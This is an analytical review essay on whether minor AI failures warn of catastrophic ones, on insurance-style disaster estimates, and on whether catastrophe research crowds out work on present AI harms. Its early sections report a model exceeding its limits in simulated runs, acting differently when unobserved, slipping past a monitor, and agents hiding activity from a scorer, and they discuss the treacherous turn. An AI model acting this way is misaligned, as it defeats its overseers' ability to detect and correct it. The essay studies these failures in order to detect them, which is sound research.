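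Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which a model could solve the exercise only by going outside its limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on separate tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. We would expect these results if small and large failures share causes. But Anthropic chose these tests after it knew about the incident and compared only a few models, and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

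### A clean record

The most worrying case for relying on small failures as warnings is the treacherous turn, in which an AI system hides its aims until it can achieve them. Small failures would then become rarer as the danger grew, and the first visible failure might be catastrophic.

A perfect test record could be a slightly bad sign. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model is hiding hostile aims, and gives it 100 tests. A harmless but imperfect model passes each test 99% of the time, so it has a 37% chance of passing them all. A hostile model that recognises the tests will pass every one. A perfect score therefore raises the chance that the model is hostile from 1% to about 2.7%.

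Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are observed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of the company's new monitors would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Cotra thinks that the agents at OpenAI could easily have hidden their activity if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer, and that there may be no clearer warning before it is too late.

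A threshold doesn't solve this problem, since a researcher who studies only catastrophes would have no failures to examine. Unless a model can deceive people perfectly on its first try, some attempts should fail, and those small failures would be worth studying. The disguised actions at OpenAI may be an example. The argument is a good reason not to treat fewer incidents as proof of safety, but it is also a reason to value the incidents people do catch more highly.

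### Pricing a disaster in advance

If we can't infer the size of the largest failures from small ones, we could instead estimate it directly. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying an exercise that the US Treasury uses for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a programme in which the government shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with insurers. Each year, Treasury officials describe an imaginary attack in detail and ask insurers what they would have to pay.

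In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The officials specify where the plane crashes and assume that cloud service returns within a week. Each insurer works out its losses, such as property damage and disability claims, and the government's share of the cost. For an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the total was more than $240 billion.

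Nearly all but the smallest insurers in the programme have to take part, and at least 90% respond. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the programme costs $4–7 million a year. They expect an AI version to help officials think of precautions even if the loss estimates are rough, and to calm exaggerated fears, because insurers are used to putting money behind their judgements.

To compare risks, though, people need to know how likely a disaster is as well as how large the loss would be. Insurers in the exercise estimate only the loss if the attack happens, and the officials who write the scenario don't have to say how likely it is. A $240 billion disaster has an expected loss of $240 million a year if its annual chance is 1 in 1,000, but $2.4 million if the chance is 1 in 100,000. The exercise therefore seems unlikely to correct anyone who exaggerates the probability of a disaster.

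Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off further disasters, which would make an exercise about one site too small. They reply that many of the losses would resemble those insurers already study, and that nobody can know whether the method works until someone tries it. People also thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, is less confident about stretching the existing programme. It told the Treasury that the programme wasn't designed for the features of cyber risk, and that most cyber incidents at US companies probably don't count as terrorism. This objection applies more to insuring cyber losses through the programme than to asking insurers about hypothetical ones.

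The method suits mid-sized disasters. Insurers could price the risk of a week-long cloud computing outage, but they have no useful way to price extinction, which would leave no one to file a claim, or a gradual loss of political power, which no policy covers.

### Data that could settle it

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst, ideally with independent researchers. Both would help, but to tell whether small failures predict large ones, researchers would also need to know how many times each model ran without failing, what it had access to, and what stopped each failure from getting worse.

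With those records, they could copy Yorio and Moore's method and check whether models that cheat more on minor tasks later cause serious incidents more often. They would have to record the minor faults before anyone knew about the serious ones, and compare models with similar access and amounts of use. Otherwise the most popular model would look the most dangerous because people used it more.

This would take a lot of data. Suppose models that rarely cheat break into an outside system once in every 20,000 test runs, and models that often cheat break in twice as often. With 100,000 runs of each kind of model, researchers would expect five and ten break-ins, a difference that could easily be chance. With a million runs of each, they would expect 50 and 100, which would be convincing. AI companies already have transcripts on this scale, but in most of them the model may never have had an opportunity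 to break into anything.

Experiments would be needed to show whether the link is causal. If removing a model's habit of minor cheating also reduced sabotage in tests not used in training, that would be evidence that the two share causes. If experiments on many models found no change in sabotage, a severity threshold would exclude much less of the useful evidence than its critics suppose.

Researchers could test whether small failures warn of a treacherous turn by training some models to hide a harmful goal until a convincing opportunity arose, then asking a separate team to identify those models from their minor faults alone. If the team usually succeeded, small failures might be useful warnings even when a model was trying to avoid them. If the team did no better than chance, even a complete incident database might give no warning of a treacherous turn.

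## Does attention to catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Many critics say catastrophe-focused work takes attention and money away from people AI is already harming. In 2023, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that calling existing harms less important than hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses AI executives of deliberately changing the subject. But companies can find this charge useful too. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also complained in 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, collected Buolamwini's and Clegg's remarks and several like them, and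 noted that hardly anyone making the charge offered evidence.

Attention is limited, but time spent on extinction does not necessarily reduce time spent on bias. A legislator who spends an afternoon on AI extinction might otherwise have spent it on biased hiring, or on an unrelated issue such as farm subsidies. Crowding out could also take three forms: the public might worry less about present harms, researchers studying catastrophic and present harms might stop working together, and funders and lawmakers might give present harms less money and time. Researchers have directly tested the effect on public worry, but there is much less evidence about funding and lawmaking.

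### What the public worries about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

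The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If people had a fixed amount of worry to share out, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how the headlines changed those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
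|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their results for the chance that some would look real by luck. After that, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, was just short of significance (p = 0.051). Participants may have thought a biased algorithm mattered less after reading about the end of humanity. But the fall didn't recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement.

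In every group in the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

A survey like this is a limited test of crowding out because participants can give every harm a ten, while newspapers have limited space. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, not of years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to a forced choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. It would be more revealing to give people $100 to divide among AI harms and unrelated causes, and see which received less money after the participants read about extinction.

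A survey of students also offers two smaller pieces of evidence that concern about catastrophe does not crowd out concern about other harms. The researcher who ran it reported the results in an article hosted by AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI risk. Students prompted to think about AI safety expressed more support for solving problems in AI ethics. Students who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI ethics, though this may be because some people worry more about everything.

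Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. If they are right, warnings of extinction are too weak to displace much public concern about other harms.

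### Searches and headlines

Grunewald looked at what happened to attention in 2023, when interest in extinction risk surged after the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and a public statement on extinction signed by the heads of several AI companies. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, acknowledges being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

Part of the analysis uses Google searches since January 2022. Interest in almost everything about AI was rising, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. The middle column of the table shows how much the model estimates searches for a topic change when interest in extinction rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the searches normally vary. The last column shows the actual change in searches after the surge.

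| Search topic | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |

Grunewald concludes that interest in extinction didn't reduce interest in present harms, with the possible exception of copyright. But the estimate for "AI ethics" is also slightly negative, and its interval excludes zero. Searches for that topic rose by one standard deviation, though they might have risen further without the surge. These estimates depend on how well the model controls for general excitement about AI, and Grunewald admits that it leaves out other influences.

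Interest in a critic is also a poor measure of interest in the harms she studies. Someone who looked up Emily Bender after reading her attack on the pause letter was following the argument about extinction and may have learned nothing about wage theft. Grunewald also found that AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge, but this measure has the same problem.

News coverage is a better guide to which harms people hear about. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted a worldwide sample of news articles by the risks they discussed. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks and a third (32.9%) covered legal and rights-related ones, including discrimination in 13.0% and privacy in 13.6%. Journalists were still writing about present harms, but we can't tell from these figures how many more such articles they would have written if nobody had been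 talking about extinction.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and linked any two authors who had written one together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of the links were between members of the same field. If the two fields were the same size and people chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about half.

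The method produces some of the separation between the two fields. It assigns authors to a field by the keywords in their papers and links people who have written a paper together, so a joint safety paper both links two people and makes them count more as safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but that doesn't correct for this problem. They also found that 51% of the authors in the network had published work with keywords from both fields.

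Their measure of distance, the number of steps from one author to another through a chain of co-authors, also gives a less dramatic picture. Of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics.

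The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile. That may be true, but research networks generally have a few prolific people who write papers with many others. This accounts for most of the concentration, since the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels.

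Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. 95.4% of the papers scored low on both.

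Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this disengagement and describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. But the scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on helping image classifiers recognize blurred photographs has no particular reason to mention discrimination in lending, but it gets the same score as one whose authors avoided the subject on purpose.

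Of the other 163 papers, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without examining the disagreements, 59 tried to connect the fields, and 32 rejected the other field's way of seeing the problem, for example by arguing that fears about losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's view (1.48%, or 26 papers, against 0.34%, or six). Safety papers mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety (40% against 25%), but usually only in passing.

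These small numbers also depend on a difficult judgement. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed only modestly with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it also lets the model influence the people checking it. Their count also leaves out forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers might be ruder about ethics than in papers. And even if ethics researchers are more confrontational, the count doesn't show whether they have more reason to be.

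Neither study shows whether one field lost anything to the other. Heart surgeons and skin specialists seldom write papers together, but nobody concludes that one field is depriving the other of resources. Suppose safety and ethics each have 1,000 researchers, and five years later safety has 4,000 and ethics has 1,500. Their co-authorship network could look much the same whether ethics would have grown to 1,200 or 2,500 researchers without safety's growth. If safety were growing by hiring people away from ethics, their earlier co-authorships would link the two fields and make them look less separate.

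Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separation may also lead each field to rediscover what the other already knows, and to miss problems that need both. None of the 59 papers that tried to connect the fields covered making models robust to attack, although about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Yet safeguards can harm some groups of users, as the filters for toxic language did.

### Where the money goes

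Funding for catastrophe research has grown sharply. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, though some of the money passes through two funders and is counted twice.

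The most visible effort to address other harms is Humanity AI. Its ten backers announced that they would spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, 2025). Its first pooled grants came to $8 million, on top of the $10 million open call (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). By comparison, Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for a single new alignment organisation, Resolution.

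| Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and building the field | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | "AI resilience", including biological and cyber risks | $250 million expected in 2026 |
| Humanity AI | AI's effects on democracy, education, work, the arts and security | $500 million over five years |
| OpenAI Foundation | Community organisations | $50 million, plus $50 million in 2026 |

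Funding for the two kinds of work is hard to compare fairly. Universities, governments and companies also pay for research on bias and privacy, so Humanity AI's budget is only part of the total. But much of what Humanity AI funds isn't research. The MacArthur Foundation says the first grants went to work such as public education about AI, journalism and helping communities shape standards. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience money covers AI's effects on young people as well as possible catastrophes, and the foundation's community grants go to local nonprofits, not to studies of bias. Still, the funding left out of this comparison would have to be very large to close a gap of this size.

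Work on catastrophic AI risks can receive far more money than work on other AI harms without taking money from it. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from two donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. It is also giving more to global health and farm animal welfare this year. If its staff decided that extinction was impossible, the AI safety money would be more likely to go to malaria nets than to hiring audits. Its new programme for founders, Project Tailwind, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, but the founders of an auditing company have lost funding only if they would otherwise have been eligible for it.

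Displacement is more likely when a donor has already decided to spend a fixed sum on AI. The OpenAI Foundation is partly such a donor, and so far it has increased both kinds of giving. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes the first $50 million for community groups and a promise of another $50 million in 2026. Grunewald also found no sign of displacement in 2023. In August of that year, after interest in extinction surged, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But a few grants made within months of the surge can only rule out a sudden collapse in funding for other harms.

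Money could also crowd out other work by raising salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to pay more to compete for the best people, and it says that a staff shortage is the main limit on its own growth. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 full-time employees already work on its AI safety grants. A graduate who can look inside a language model could search for either racial bias or hidden goals. If the job searching for hidden goals pays twice as much, a fairness laboratory may lose its best applicant even though its own budget hasn't changed. This seems to be one of the more plausible ways catastrophe research could hurt other work, but none of the evidence so far measures it.

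### Laws and summits

Attention to one agenda has sometimes helped the other. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few months after the surge in 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Tech Policy Press attributes this breadth to the word "safety", which was vague enough to cover people's different concerns. Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and elections. But bills are easy to introduce, and the executive order doesn't show how much time officials later spent on each subject.

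The UK's AI Safety Summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments could handle those problems better. Grunewald finds this reasonable, since an environmental summit would also tend to discuss climate change and leave litter to local councils. But the summit also gave Vice President Kamala Harris an audience when she asked whether an abusive partner's threat to use deepfakes against a woman is not "existential for her".

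The British institute that grew out of the summit later dropped bias from its remit but kept fraud and child sexual abuse, so a focus on catastrophe can't fully explain the change. The draft Great American AI Act is a clearer danger, because if it overrode a state's rule on testing models for bias, the loss would be easy to trace to the act.

Environmental policy has a longer record of the same problem. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and one could argue that climate change has drawn attention away from it. Grunewald notes that this share has fallen in high- and middle-income countries over the past three decades. It might have fallen faster if governments had cared less about the climate, but we can't observe what would have happened.

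### How to find out

The survey experiments make it hard to argue that hearing about extinction stops people caring about bias. But Buolamwini's complaint was about resources and legislators' attention, and the evidence leaves that question open. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, reaches the same judgement about the experiments. Grunewald thinks people should argue about the size of the risks instead, since agreement on that would end the dispute over distraction. Agreement would end much of it, but people who agreed on every probability would still need to know whether funding one kind of work reduces funding for the other.

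Researchers could test whether attention to catastrophe crowds out other harms by comparing foundations that adopt a severity threshold with similar ones that don't. Suppose ten foundations adopt one and their yearly grants for work on bias fall from $20 million to $12 million, while grants at ten similar foundations rise from $20 million to $24 million. The thresholds would have cost that work about $12 million a year, unless other donors made up the difference. The comparison would be misleading if the foundations that adopted a threshold were already losing interest in bias, so researchers would need records from several years before the change.

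Researchers could test whether catastrophe crowds out other harms in legislatures by studying sudden events whose timing had nothing to do with biased hiring, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They could count hearings and parliamentary questions on bias, fraud and unrelated subjects in the months before and after many such events, in several countries. The critics would be right about legislative attention if the extra time spent on catastrophe came from bias and fraud, and wrong if it came from subjects such as transport and farming.

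The effect on people's careers may be the easiest to measure. Researchers could compare the later careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place on an AI safety fellowship with those of applicants who narrowly got in. If 30 out of 100 narrowly rejected applicants went into fairness research, compared with five out of 100 who were narrowly accepted, every hundred places would take 25 people away from that field. If most of those rejected took ordinary software jobs instead, the fellowships would be taking almost no one away from it.
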